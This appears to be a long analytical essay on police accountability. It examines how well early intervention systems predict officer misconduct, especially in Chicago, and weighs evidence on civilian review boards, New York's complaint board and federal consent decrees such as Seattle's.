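Thresholds do better in at least one place. In an unnamed large American department, Russek and Fitzpatrick found 11 adverse events per 100 officers over two years, counting suspensions, sustained complaints and off-duty complaints about domestic incidents or substance use. The rate was 29 per 100 among the 1% of officers whom a rule-based system ranked highest, and 50 per 100 among the top 1% chosen by a statistical model trained on the same department's records. The Crime Lab builds such models, so it has an interest in the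 comparison. But researchers in Charlotte, North Carolina, also reported 75% more correct flags and 20% fewer false ones when a model replaced a rule-based system.

Rules and models probably differ partly because few departments base their choice of rules on tests. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, also of the Crime Lab, write in *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (2024) that departments often decide which events count, and how much, through guesswork and legal negotiation.

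### What Chicago's records could predict

The most detailed evidence on prediction comes from Chicago. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) drew on records of 12,000 to 13,000 officers a year from 2010 to 2018, including complaints, force reports, arrests, attendance and assignments. It used up to five years of an officer's history to predict misconduct over the next two. On-duty misconduct meant a sustained complaint about something like excessive force or a wrongful arrest, while off-duty misconduct meant any complaint about matters such as domestic incidents, drugs or alcohol. The study scored each officer with a model trained without that officer's data, so the scores did not depend on memorized outcomes.

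The area under the curve was 75% for on-duty misconduct and 68% for off-duty misconduct. Those figures are similar to the 65% to 73% that Stoddard and colleagues cite for six tools that predict whether defendants will be rearrested or skip court.

About 1.9% of officers had on-duty misconduct in a two-year period, compared with 12.3% of the roughly 120 officers in the top 1% of predicted risk. That is more than six times the average, but because the base rate was so low, nearly nine in ten of these high-risk officers had no sustained on-duty complaint in the period, and a department that treated the flag as proof of bad character would usually be wrong.

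Most misconduct also came from officers the model would not have flagged. The riskiest 2% accounted for 10% of on-duty misconduct, and the riskiest 5%, about 600 officers, accounted for 22%. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox, in which a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk.

A much simpler method came fairly close to matching the machine learning model. Stoddard and colleagues ranked officers by the number of complaints in the past two years, proven or not, and flagged the top 5%. By their figures, this caught roughly 17% of the officers with later on-duty misconduct, compared with 22% for the model. Flagging officers at random would catch 5%.

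By one estimate, a system that ranks officers by complaints costs about $500,000 to set up, compared with up to $5 million for a machine learning model. The difference matters most for small departments, which have too few officers to train a good model but account for more than 60% of killings by American police.

Sorting past complaints into broad categories improved the predictions, but adding details, such as whether an officer had used a firearm or an open hand, barely helped. Officers with many minor incidents were a greater risk than officers with a single serious one, and this also held in public data from New York.

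Officers at the highest risk on duty were also more likely to get into trouble off duty. About 18% of officers in the top 1% for on-duty risk had an off-duty complaint within two years, nearly four times the department's average. A class on the use of force may be the wrong response for an officer whose main problem is alcohol.

### Should unproven complaints count?

In Chicago, investigators sustained only 3.1% of on-duty complaints, or about 90 a year out of 2,915. A system that counts every complaint therefore relies mostly on allegations that investigators did not sustain. Police unions object to this. A review of 178 union contracts, which Stoddard and colleagues cite, found at least 87 that limited the use of an officer's disciplinary history. Some required the department to destroy records as little as six months after the event.

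Officers argue that some of these complaints describe things that never happened, and that people who hold a grudge or face charges have reasons to complain. An officer should not have a false allegation on file for years because it improves an algorithm's predictions. Judges and lawyers have the same argument about whether a defendant's risk score should include arrests that never led to a conviction.

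On the other hand, a complaint that is "not sustained" isn't necessarily false, because many complaints come down to one person's word against another's. Investigators may not be even-handed either. Bryan Stroube's study of Chicago, which appears in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, found that Black and white officers drew allegations at about the same rate, but investigators sustained more of those against Black officers. Investigators also sustained fewer of the allegations made by Black residents. A system that counts only sustained complaints would reproduce both patterns.

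Leaving out unproven complaints makes the predictions much worse. In Chicago, a model that used only sustained complaints lost nearly half its predictive ability. In their policy brief, the researchers call its flags "not much better than random guessing", which is slightly too strong. About 3% of the officers who had a sustained complaint in the previous five years later had another, while about 2% of all officers later had one. Among the same number of officers with the most complaints of any kind, 5% later had a sustained complaint.

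The weight given to an unproven complaint should depend on its consequences for the officer. If a flag leads to a private conversation or an offer of counselling, a mistake means an uncomfortable hour for the officer. If it affects promotion, the officer has a right to contest the evidence. A department can count all complaints when deciding whether to offer support, and only sustained ones when deciding whether to punish. That works only if officers believe the two uses will stay separate, but lawyers suing the city may be able to subpoena the database.

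Weak investigations cause a second problem, because the Chicago model learned to predict sustained complaints. If well-connected officers escape adverse findings, the model may learn which officers have influence instead of which ones misbehave. Stoddard and colleagues could test this because the share of on-duty complaints that investigators sustained rose sharply from 2017, after the department issued body-worn cameras and the city overhauled its complaints agency. Complaints, force reports and police shootings all fell over the same period, so worse behaviour is unlikely to explain the rise.

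The researchers trained one model on the earlier records and another on the later ones, then compared which officers each model flagged in the later period. Of the officers whom only the later model flagged, 22% went on to commit misconduct, against 6% of those whom only the earlier model flagged and 2.9% of all officers. Training on the earlier records had caused the model to miss a group of high-risk officers. The earlier model was still useful, since officers flagged by both had the highest rate, 27%. But an algorithm trained on an agency's weak investigations will tend not to flag the officers whom the investigators excused.

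### Do flags punish active officers?

Officers often complain that these systems treat a heavy workload as a sign of risk. An officer who makes a hundred arrests a year will attract more complaints than one who makes five. If the system flags the busy officer, colleagues may learn to do less, a form of de-policing.

To test this, Stoddard and colleagues estimated the typical risk score for each officer's unit, role, arrests and stops, then flagged the officers whose actual scores exceeded it the most. The new list still included 70% of the officers flagged by the original on-duty model. Where the lists differed, the original model predicted misconduct better. Workload and assignment together explained 41% of the variation in on-duty scores and 18% in off-duty scores.

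Evidence from officers who moved supports the same conclusion. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2018), the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's summary of work by Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach, reports that the number of allegations against Chicago officers did not change when they switched districts. It should have changed if the complaints had come mainly from working in a difficult area.

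This is a good answer for the model that Chicago's researchers favoured, which predicts sustained complaints. A model that predicts all complaints, proven or not, was noticeably more strongly linked to officers' activity. The simple ranking by complaints that the researchers recommend to small departments is probably more exposed to the objection, because active officers do collect more complaints. Officers who think that arrests get them flagged may also make fewer arrests, even if they are wrong about the system.

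### Why flagged officers improve without help

Most departments judge their system by comparing flagged officers before and after the intervention, and the results usually look excellent. In the case studies by Walker and colleagues, complaints against flagged officers in Minneapolis fell 67%, from 1.95 to 0.65 per officer a year, and in New Orleans they fell 62%, from 1.66 to 0.63. In Miami-Dade, the share of flagged officers with no force reports rose from 4% before the intervention to half afterwards. These findings helped spread the systems across the United States.

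Regression to the mean could produce falls of that size on its own. Suppose 1,000 equally good officers each average one complaint a year, and the actual number varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution. In a given year, about 368 officers will have no complaints, 368 will have one, 184 will have two, and 80 will have three or more. The usual threshold flags those 80, who average 3.3 complaints that year but can be expected to average one the next, even if their conduct doesn't change.

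These officers were flagged only because they had bad luck, so the next year they average one complaint, like everyone else. Complaints against the flagged group have fallen by 70%. If the department had sent them all on a course, the course would appear to have caused the fall.

Real officers differ, so the second column below assumes that 100 of the 1,000 are problem officers who average 2.8 complaints a year and that the other 900 average 0.8. The department still averages one complaint per officer.

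| | All officers alike | 100 problem officers among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged at three or more complaints | 80 | 96 |
| Their average that year | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Their average the next year, with no intervention | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Apparent improvement | 70% | 48% |

Complaints against the flagged officers fall by about half even without any intervention. Of the 96 officers flagged, 43 are ordinary officers who had a bad year. The threshold also misses 47 of the 100 problem officers because they happened to have a good year.

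The New Orleans figures cover two years on each side of the intervention, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. Walker and colleagues also urge caution because all three departments were trying to raise standards generally, and two changed their systems during the study. The researchers had no data on arrests, so they could not tell whether officers had just done less police work. The Miami-Dade percentages come from only 28 officers. The declines may include a real benefit, but a study without a comparison group cannot show how large it is.

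### Studies that compare

A comparison group solves the problem if its members had similarly bad records, because their luck will even out too. *Intervention With Problem Officers* (Worden, Kim and colleagues, 2013) compared 118 officers who attended one agency's Officer-Civilian Interaction School with 118 matched officers who did not. Complaints and use of force afterwards changed by very similar amounts in the two groups. Officers who attended made fewer arrests afterwards, particularly arrests they initiated themselves.

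The officers were not assigned at random. Supervisors may have sent officers they knew to be worse than their records suggested, which would hide a benefit. This is still a much better test than a before-and-after comparison, and it found no improvement and a possible drop in police activity.

Katz and colleagues used an interrupted time series to test whether the trend in problem behaviour across the Phoenix department changed when it introduced its EIS. They found no significant decrease. Because this method follows the whole force, including officers nobody flagged, it avoids the error of studying officers only when their conduct is at its worst. However, the study is weakened by ending in 2020, when the pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's murder changed policing. It also cannot separate a poor intervention from poor selection, because even an excellent course will achieve little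 if the thresholds send the wrong officers to it.

Other results are mixed. Russek and Fitzpatrick's review mentions evaluations in Victoria, Australia, and in New Zealand that found fewer complaints after an EIS, and an American evaluation that found no significant effect. All are before-and-after comparisons.

Some interventions have better evidence that they work when departments try them separately from an EIS. In a randomized trial in Seattle, supervisors held a structured conversation with officers about a recent encounter, asking what the officer had been thinking at each point. Officers were 16% to 50% less likely to use force afterwards, depending on the estimate, and 12% less likely to resolve an incident with an arrest. The largest fall in force was short-lived and appeared about six weeks after the conversation.

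Chicago tested a course that taught officers to question their first reading of a situation before acting on it. In a trial of more than 2,000 officers, the course reduced use of force by 22% and discretionary arrests, such as those for disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, by 23%, according to WTTW News' *Behavioral Science-Based Police Training Program Led to Drops in Use of Force*.

These trials complicate the worry about arrests. The officers Worden and colleagues studied also made fewer arrests, which looked like a drawback. If those officers used to make the missing arrests out of frustration, the drop is part of the benefit. A count of all arrests cannot separate arrests made out of frustration from other arrests, so an evaluation needs to record what the arrests were for.

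Chicago was the obvious place to test both the flagging and the intervention in one trial. Such a trial would flag officers with a good model, randomly assign some of them to the intervention, and compare misconduct in the two groups.

### The Chicago system that never reached the city

The Crime Lab began working on Chicago's Officer Support System in 2016. A federal court order from 2019 requires the police department to have an EIS. The department started a pilot in one South Side district in September 2020. Officers found the first version hard to use, and a second followed in April 2021. According to WTTW News' *System Designed to Alert Chicago Police Brass About Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2023), the Crime Lab's executive director, Roseanna Ander, told the police superintendent in a letter that the lab considered the system ready for the whole city by May 2021.

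According to the letter, supervisors in the pilot district did not appear to deal with alerts promptly. The department then moved many of the staff who ran the system to patrol. The other 21 districts never received the system, and the pilot does not seem to have led to a trial of its effect on misconduct. The predictions had passed a careful statistical test, but the project failed at the stage where supervisors had to read the alerts and act on them.

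The department has since abandoned that system and hired a company, Benchmark Analytics, to build another. WTTW News' *Chicago Paid $2.7M for System Designed to Flag Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2026) reports that the new system is due to launch by the end of June 2027. The city could not produce any record of a competitive process for the contract. The city council required monthly progress reports, but the police posted single paragraphs with few specifics.

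Police officials expect the new system to flag about 4% of the department's 12,312 employees each year. They say this group will account for roughly a quarter of all investigations and 30% of serious disciplinary cases. That would be somewhat better than the Crime Lab's model, whose top 5% accounted for 22% of on-duty misconduct, although the two systems' figures cover different outcomes. Officials say they won't use the flags for discipline or promotion, but as of June 2026 the department had not yet written the policy barring such use.

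### How much is there to gain?

Even a perfectly implemented system would have a limited effect. *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated* (Chalfin and Kaplan, 2020) ranked Chicago officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by complaints early in their careers, then simulated replacing the worst 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking. This would have reduced use-of-force complaints by only 6% over the following ten years. The abstract of the later version, which Invisible Institute reproduces, gives 4% to 6%.

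The figure seems too low next to the claim that 2% of officers cause half of all misconduct, but part of that concentration is an illusion. Chalfin and Kaplan give the example of a city with 1,000 officers that receives five serious complaints, each against a different officer. In that city, 0.5% of officers account for all the complaints, and this would be true even if every officer were equally likely to receive one.

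Researchers tested how much of the concentration of complaints in Chicago could be due to chance by randomly reassigning the city's real complaints to its officers in a simulation. The top 2% of officers had received 26.2% of force complaints over five years, while the top 2% in the simulation received 18.3%. Chance could therefore account for most of the concentration, and some officers who looked like bad apples were what the researchers call "unlucky apples". For complaints of all kinds, which are more common, the top 2% received 14.4% in reality and 7.4% in the simulation.

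Replacing an officer also doesn't eliminate complaints, because the new officer will receive some too. And a department has to choose whom to replace before the misconduct happens, which Chicago's lawsuits show is a serious limitation. The city paid $197.7 million over police misconduct from 2019 to 2021, and $91.3 million of it went to cases naming 116 officers with more than one payout against them. These officers were about 1% of the force and accounted for nearly half the money, but they were identified only in hindsight. When Rozema and Schanzenbach identified the worst 1% of Chicago officers from earlier civilian allegations, they estimated that replacing them would have saved a little over $6 million between 2009 and 2014. The gap is far too large to be explained by the different periods.

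Training the riskiest officers instead of replacing them can prevent a similarly limited share of misconduct. If a course reduces misconduct by 20%, as Stoddard and colleagues assume, giving it to the riskiest 5% of officers, who account for 22% of on-duty misconduct, would prevent about 4% of all on-duty misconduct, compared with 20% if every officer took it. They therefore recommend that a department give a helpful resource to all its officers if it can afford to, and use predictions only to decide who gets scarce resources.

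Prediction can still save money. The same researchers estimate that using a ranking by complaints to choose 5% of officers for training would save Chicago about $882,000 a year in lawsuits and investigations, compared with choosing the same number at random. That would repay the $500,000 cost within a year. But the estimate assumes that the 20% effect holds for flagged officers, which nobody has tested.

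Chalfin and Kaplan conclude that an EIS can make a large difference only if it changes the behavior of the unflagged majority of officers, by making them expect that someone will notice misconduct. But in Chicago, the Crime Lab and the police presented their system as a wellness program, partly to avoid a challenge from the union, which had blocked an earlier system in the 1990s. A program that promises officers no consequences is unlikely to deter them.

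There is evidence from Chicago that consequences change officers' behaviour. Rozema and Schanzenbach found that an officer's misconduct fell after investigators sustained an allegation against them. Neither desk duty nor a withdrawal from police work explained the drop. They think officers changed their conduct because they were worried about promotion, pay and desirable assignments. But investigators sustained only about 3% of on-duty complaints, so few Chicago officers ever had an allegation sustained.

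## Does civilian review change policing?

If officers behave better after investigators sustain a complaint against them, as the Chicago research suggests, it matters who investigates. Civilian review brings people from outside the force into that process. Supporters hope that boards will sustain more of the complaints that deserve it, improve officers' conduct and win the public's trust. A board could achieve one of these without the others. It could sustain twice as many complaints without improving officers' conduct, for example, because the police chief ignores its findings. Residents could also trust a board that achieves little.

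### What boards can do

*Management of Police Misconduct Investigations* (Ba, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023), an unfinished draft, identified 69 civilian bodies that deal with complaints about the 100 largest American police agencies, including some inspectors general and police commissions. Of these, 59 could take complaints, 46 could investigate on their own, 42 could issue subpoenas and 40 could recommend discipline. Only the five in Rochester, Cleveland, Milwaukee, Detroit and St. Louis County could impose it. Subpoena power is therefore fairly common among bodies overseeing the biggest agencies, although few boards nationwide have it.

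A board may have powers that it never uses, or lack jurisdiction over the cases that led to its creation. St. Louis set up a board after an officer killed Michael Brown in nearby Ferguson. Krishnamurthy (2023) reports in *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing* that the city's police shot 53 people over the next six years, 27 of them fatally, and that the board reviewed none of those cases. Houston's board consists of unpaid volunteers who are not allowed to announce their findings. A former oversight supervisor in Chicago told Krishnamurthy that the board there could fire or suspend officers but never did.

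### Do boards sustain more complaints?

Studies disagree on whether civilian oversight makes complaints more likely to be sustained. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, a 2006 study by Hickman, based on a federal survey of police agencies, found that complaints were less likely to be sustained at agencies with civilian oversight. Terrill and Ingram (2016) studied eight cities and found that the odds of an allegation being sustained were 78% higher where civilians had a role in reviewing complaints. If a department without civilian review sustained 10% of allegations, 78% higher odds would raise the share to about 16.5%.

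Both results could be correct, because the share of complaints sustained depends on which complaints are filed and which are counted. In a 2015 federal survey that Krishnamurthy cites, only about 4% of people who said they had experienced police misconduct filed a formal complaint. A board that makes complaining easier may attract many more cases that are hard to prove. The share sustained would then fall even if investigators handled every case better.

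The share of complaints a review board sustains depends heavily on which complaints are counted. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board’s Investigations* found that the city's board closed 8,801 complaints between January 2024 and June 2025 and sustained 1,375. That is 16% of all closed complaints, but 40% of the 3,445 that the board fully investigated. Most of the others went to mediation or ended early because the board could not complete an investigation. Two cities with identical investigators could therefore report very different rates if only one of them counted complaints that were not fully investigated.

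Terrill and Ingram also studied only eight cities, so any other difference between the cities' complaint systems could explain the gap. At most, the two studies support the conclusion that civilian involvement can raise the share of complaints sustained in some places.

### Do officers behave differently?

The broadest study of police conduct, by Krishnamurthy, covers 242 cities with more than 100,000 residents between 1980 and 2020. It compares each city that created a board with up to 20 cities that had none over five years, giving more weight to those with a similar population, police budget and number of officers. Boards had no detectable effect on killings by police, arrests for minor offences such as loitering and disorderly conduct, or the share of homicides that police solved.

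Killings were slightly higher than expected in four of the five years after a city created a board, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Minor arrests fell by about 9%, which could also be due to chance. Arrests of Black residents for minor offences fell significantly in the first year, by nearly 120 per 100,000 residents, but then returned to their earlier level. The temporary drop could be a brief reaction to public attention or a chance result among many estimates.

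These results do not prove that boards are useless. A confidence interval centred on a 9% fall in minor arrests that includes zero must also include a fall of roughly 18%, which would be worthwhile. The study also leaves out much of what boards handle, such as insults, unjustified searches and refusals to take a complaint. It provides good evidence against a large effect on killings and arrests, but little evidence about everyday treatment.

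Kim (2022), in *The Effect of Civilian Oversight on Police Organizational Performance*, used a different method and reached a similar result. Kim compared agencies that had civilian oversight with agencies that had none but were similar in other measured characteristics. Arrests, crime, deadly force and killings of officers did not differ significantly, but agencies with oversight solved a share of crimes that was 2.71 percentage points lower. Officers under scrutiny may put less effort into investigations. It may also be that places where residents distrust the police are more likely to create boards, and that those residents are less willing to act as witnesses. Because Kim tested five outcomes, the one significant result could also be due to chance.

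Boards may work better alongside other changes. Krishnamurthy cites a 2021 study by Headley suggesting that boards may deter police violence in departments with many minority officers. But the study compares departments with one another rather than following them as they change. A city that hires a diverse force and also creates a board probably differs in other ways, such as who runs the city.

Better evidence comes from Chicago, because chance largely decided which supervising investigator handled each complaint. Some supervisors opened more investigations than others because they were more likely to obtain the sworn statement needed to proceed. In *Strengthening police oversight*, Jordan and Kim (2025) compared officers whose complaints went to supervisors who opened many investigations with officers whose complaints went to supervisors who opened few. The first group drew fewer new complaints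 during the first three months.

That suggests an open investigation can restrain an officer. The effect on police work was less stable. *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022), the working version, reports that officers under the more active supervisors made more arrests before a scandal hit the department, but the effect reversed afterwards. Three months is also a short time, and an officer may be careful only until the case closes. The study is about how hard investigators try, so it does not settle whether civilians investigate better than police.

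### Why scandals spoil the comparison

Most boards were created after a crisis, so comparisons with other cities can make them look more or less effective than they are. If police killed unusually many people in the crisis year, regression to the mean alone would bring the number down, and the board would seem to have prevented deaths.

Studies can also underestimate a board's effect. If a scandal exposes a department whose conduct is getting worse, a board that slows the decline would look like a failure. Officers may also make fewer stops after a scandal because they fear being filmed, and a study that only compares force before and after the board's start date would attribute any resulting drop to the board.

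Cities with boards are larger, more diverse and have more police resources than those without, so Krishnamurthy's matching reduces the problem. The groups also followed similar trends beforehand. However, the study matches cities on size, demographics, budget and officers, and a city of the same size that had no scandal is still a poor guide to what a city in crisis would have done without a board. Cities that had a similar scandal but narrowly rejected a board would be a better comparison. Several cities have voted on whether to create one. Nashville approved its board by 59% to 41%, but closer votes elsewhere could provide such a test.

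### Can complaining make things worse?

In New York, more complaints by Black residents were followed by more police stops of Black residents. *Complaints about police misconduct have adverse effects for Black civilians* (Kraft and Newman, 2023) compared monthly changes in complaints to the city's civilian review board with changes in recorded stops from 2003 to 2014. For most of that time, the police used "stop and frisk" widely, peaking at about 60,000 stops a month in 2011. A federal judge ruled the program unconstitutional in 2013.

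Their model predicts that after a surge of 330 complaints by Black residents, the largest monthly rise in the data, stops of Black people would increase from about 18,000 to 20,000 the next month, or more than five extra stops per complaint. After a surge of 100 complaints by white residents, stops of white people would fall from about 3,500 to 3,000 over four months. Complaints by Latino residents had no clear relationship with stops.

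Kraft and Newman suspect retaliation and checked whether the pattern of stops fit that explanation. Officers usually learn about a complaint within two to four weeks, when the board arranges an interview. Complaints that ended before anyone contacted the officer had no effect on later stops. The rise in stops followed only complaints against white officers, and appeared only in stops that officers had chosen to make without a victim's report or an ongoing investigation. It was concentrated in heavily Black precincts in Brooklyn, and complaints in neighbouring boroughs did not predict it.

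Those checks make it hard to attribute the rise to a citywide change, such as the weather or an increase in crime, but they don't rule out other explanations. Officers who know they are under investigation may start recording stops that they would not have recorded before. Recorded stops would then rise without any increase in actual stops, much as reports of domestic violence rose in São Paulo after officers got cameras. This would also explain why the rise appeared only when officers knew about the complaint, but not why recorded stops of white people fell.

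A local crackdown could also cause both complaints and stops to rise. If officers start treating people more roughly before they start stopping more of them, complaints will rise a month before stops do. Some of the checks compare a significant result in one group with an insignificant result in another, which does not show that the groups differ.

The data are monthly totals. The board removed the exact dates and anything that would identify officers, and refused requests for more detail, so nobody can tell whether the officers who received the complaints made the extra stops. Retaliation is a serious possibility, and staff at the board told the researchers that the findings matched their own experience. A board with the full records could check whether an officer's stops rise after a complaint, which would protect complainants better than a promise of confidentiality.

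### Does the public trust the process more?

*Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment with 2,503 American adults. Each person read about an officer who swore at someone, used a Taser or fired a gun while serving an arrest warrant. In some versions, the police chief alone decided whether the officer had acted appropriately. In others, a civilian board also investigated and either agreed or disagreed with the chief.

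On average, adding a board did not make people think the investigation was fairer. The difference was 0.03 on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.12, which rules out any sizeable average gain. But people who strongly disliked the police, the group a board most needs to convince, did find the process fairer with one.

Disagreement between the board and the chief reduced trust in both. Trust in the chief fell by 0.35 points when the chief cleared the officer and the board did not, and by 0.41 points when the chief found misconduct and the board did not. Agreement had no significant effect. People mainly supported whoever reached the verdict they preferred. When the board found misconduct and the chief did not, 69% of Democrats sided with the board and 61% of Republicans with the chief. When the chief found misconduct and the board did not, most Democrats sided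 with the chief and most Republicans with the board.

If independent investigators find that an officer did wrong and the chief clears him, the public has good reason to trust the chief less. A board exists partly to bring such cases to light, so this study doesn't show that a board brings only trouble. The experiment also described just one imaginary case in a few sentences, while a real board builds its reputation over years. Only 12% of the participants said their own community had a board.

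People seem to care about what a board can do. In Krishnamurthy's experiment with 1,537 Chicago residents, those who read about an elected board with the power to discipline officers were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would report misconduct or attend meetings. They may not follow through, though. Krishnamurthy watched 78 board meetings in Dallas, Pittsburgh and Albany and counted only 62 public comments, 15 of them at a single meeting.

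### What happens to the New York board's findings

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board has most of the powers that other boards lack. It has been independent of the police since 1993, can issue subpoenas and had 234 staff in 2025. Since 2021 it has used the police department's penalty guidelines, so the two should rarely disagree about how severely to punish an officer. The police commissioner still makes the final decision on discipline.

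For less serious misconduct, the board recommends training or the loss of up to ten days' leave or pay. The New York City Comptroller's auditors examined 1,929 such cases that the board sent to the department between January 2024 and May 2025, counting each officer separately. The department followed the recommendation in 889 cases, or 46%. It closed 993, or 51.5%, without reviewing them, saying too little time remained before the legal deadline. It reviewed the other 47 and imposed a lighter penalty or none.

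The share accepted varied enormously between commissioners, but the auditors' figures also allow a second calculation, which leaves out the cases that nobody reviewed.

| Commissioner | Cases | Closed without review | Recommendation followed | Followed, among cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Caban, to September 2024 | 721 | 538 | 165 (23%) | 90% |
| Thomas Donlon (acting), to November 2024 | 302 | 283 | 19 (6%) | 100% |
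| Jessica Tisch, from November 2024 | 906 | 172 | 705 (78%) | 96% |

When the department reviewed a case, it nearly always agreed with the board. The difference between commissioners was how many cases they reviewed. The department argued that the auditors should exclude the unreviewed cases, which would have put the acceptance rate at 95%. The auditors refused because closing those cases was the department's own policy. They were right, because an officer goes unpunished whether the department rejects the board's finding or closes the case without reviewing it.

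The board shares the blame for the delays. Discipline must begin within 18 months of the incident, and the board took an average of 476 days to finish the cases it sustained. Finished cases waited about five months for a panel of board members to vote on them, partly because of vacant seats. Complaints rose by 68% in four years, while authorised staff grew by 21%. In the 2025 financial year, a lack of money led the board to close 1,479 complaints, more than a quarter of those it received, without investigating them.

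Even so, 577 of the 993 unreviewed cases reached the police with more than 30 working days left. From February 2023 the department generally refused cases that arrived with less than 60 days left. Tisch dropped that rule on 1 March 2025.

Serious cases move more slowly. The board recommended formal charges in 627 cases, and the department served them in 541. Of those 541, 461 were still awaiting a decision when the auditors counted. Across all 627 cases, 126 had ended in discipline, and many of the penalties were no heavier than those for minor misconduct. Only four cases had gone to trial, and all four officers were found not guilty.

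Complainants often cannot learn the result either. The police must report every penalty to the board, but in late December 2025 the board's public data still lacked the specific penalty in 325 of the 909 cases where the police had reported taking action. The department disputes this and says it had failed to report the penalty in only 11 cases.

### Would stronger boards do better?

Defenders of civilian review argue that boards fail because cities deny them power, money and access to evidence. Krishnamurthy agrees and points out that only 10.5% of the boards studied could discipline officers. But that study can't be used to test this explanation, because it includes too few strong boards and records each board's powers only when it was created.

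Two studies that compare boards by their powers support the defenders. Ali and Pirog (2019), in *Social Accountability and Institutional Change*, surveyed oversight bodies and found that those with wider authority were more likely to reduce racial disparities in policing. The Council on Criminal Justice says the survey covered 80 jurisdictions and that the gap narrowed both in arrests for disorderly conduct and in killings by police. But a 2018 conference abstract by Ali, for the same project and with the same title, reports that killings of white suspects fell and killings of Black suspects did not, which would widen the gap. The analysis may have changed before publication. The finding on disorderly conduct is more consistent and more plausible, because officers have wide discretion over those arrests.

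Ali and Nicholson-Crotty (2020), in *Examining the Accountability-Performance Link*, studied 217 cities from 1981 to 2015. They found that boards with broad authority were associated with less violent crime and fewer killings of officers, while boards with narrow authority were associated with more violent crime. A board with almost no power is unlikely to increase violent crime, so cities that create weak boards probably differ from other cities in ways the study missed. If so, cities that create strong boards may differ too, which casts doubt on the apparent benefits of broad authority. The Council notes that neither study accounted for other reforms at the time.

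New York's experience partly supports the defenders. The board has its own investigators and subpoena power, so those powers alone do not ensure that its findings count. If the board could have imposed discipline itself, the department could not have applied its 60-day rule to the board's findings, but the investigations would have been no faster. The department followed 23% of the board's recommendations under Caban and 78% under Tisch, with no change in the board's legal powers, so much of the board's influence depended on who ran the police. The next commissioner could bring back the 60-day rule.

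None of this shows whether New York officers behaved better when the department followed more of the board's recommendations. The old 60-day rule would allow a good test. Officers whose cases arrived just before the cutoff usually faced discipline, while those whose cases arrived just after it, who were probably similar, faced none. If the first group drew fewer complaints in the following years, the board's recommendations change conduct when a commissioner acts on them. Researchers would have to check that the board had not rushed its strongest cases to meet the cutoff, and they would need officer-level records that the board has so far withheld.

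## Do federal investigations and court orders change policing?

A police chief can usually ignore a civilian board's recommendations, but a federal judge can enforce a consent decree and supervise the department until it complies. Federal investigators also examine how a whole department works, while most boards deal with one complaint at a time. If outside oversight can change policing, the effect should be easiest to find in these federal cases.

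### How a case runs

The Justice Department has investigated more than 70 police departments in "pattern or practice" cases under the 1994 law. *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell, 2025) reports that many departments qualify for investigation at any time, and that officials choose among them partly based on whether a case could set standards for other departments. Investigators then review policies, training, records and the handling of complaints. They may also ride along with officers and interview commanders and residents. If they find enough evidence, the Justice Department publishes its findings and negotiates with the city in private.

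A city can contest the findings in court, but few do. *Police Reform by Decree* (2023), published by LELDF, a legal defence fund for police officers, attributes this to public pressure and the hope of better terms. The Justice Department can also limit itself to a technical assistance letter, which recommends changes that the police are free to ignore.

Once a city agrees to a decree, a monitor, if the court appoints one, checks whether the city meets each requirement. Oakland, California, had 51 requirements, including finishing 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. Compliance can take a decade or more. The Los Angeles decree, for example, ran from 2001 to 2013.

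### Do police kill fewer people under a decree?

*Going Local* (Goh, 2020) studied killings by police from 2000 to 2016 in more than 900 departments, 36 of which had faced some form of federal intervention. Official counts miss about half of these deaths, so the study used Fatal Encounters, a database built from public records, news reports and contributions from volunteers.

Killings fell by 27% after the Justice Department opened an investigation, and by 29% under decrees with a monitor. Decrees without a monitor had no significant effect. In departments that received a technical assistance letter, killings rose by 85%.

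The difference between decrees with and without a monitor fits the idea that someone has to check compliance. Goh suggests that police saw the letters as a token punishment. But a department that ignores a letter should carry on as before, so this does not easily explain why killings would nearly double. Departments that received letters probably differed from the others in some way the study missed, or were already getting worse. If so, the estimates for decrees may contain a similar error. With only 36 departments spread over several kinds of intervention, a few cities could also strongly affect any of these figures. Because investigations usually follow a notorious incident, some of the 27% fall may be regression to the mean.

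### Seattle, phase by phase

Killings are too rare to show how federal scrutiny affects officers' everyday work, so Campbell used Seattle dispatch records, which list the stops that officers started on their own initiative.

In August 2010 a Seattle officer got out of his car and, about five seconds later, shot John T. Williams, a Native American woodcarver. In December, civil liberties groups asked for a federal investigation. Justice Department officials met police leaders in February 2011, announced the investigation in March, and on 16 December reported a pattern of excessive force. A consent decree followed in July 2012.

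Until the findings came out, nobody had ordered Seattle's officers to change anything, and the number on patrol stayed about the same. Any change in their work during those months probably came from the scrutiny itself. Campbell compared each phase with the 20 months before the February meeting.

| Seattle police activity | Weekly average before | During the investigation | After the findings, to December 2013 |
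|---|---|---|---|
| All officer-initiated stops | 5,174 | 24% lower | 20% lower |
| Traffic stops | 1,164 | 43% lower | 55% lower |
| Suspicious-activity stops | 1,690 | 41% lower | 58% lower |
| Checks on premises | 826 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Other stops | 1,494 | No significant change | 41% higher |
| Arrests from all these stops | 514 | 28% lower | 40% lower |

Officers mainly cut back on the stops where they had the most choice. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55% of stops before the investigation but 94% of the decline during it. The later rise in "other" stops probably reflects relabelling, because the Justice Department had criticised the way officers handled investigative stops. Relabelling cannot affect the total number of stops, which recovered only slightly, while arrests kept falling. The last column combines seven months of negotiation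 with the first 17 months of the decree, so the decree's own effect cannot be separated out.

Campbell tested the effect on crime by comparing Seattle with a weighted average of 82 police departments that had not faced a federal investigation, with the weights chosen to match Seattle's crime rates beforehand. Over the next 34 months, serious crime in Seattle did not rise detectably compared with this average. The results rule out an increase of more than about 2.5% in violent crime or car theft. The estimate for murder is much less precise because murder is rare in Seattle, and the data are consistent with a rise of as much as 37%.

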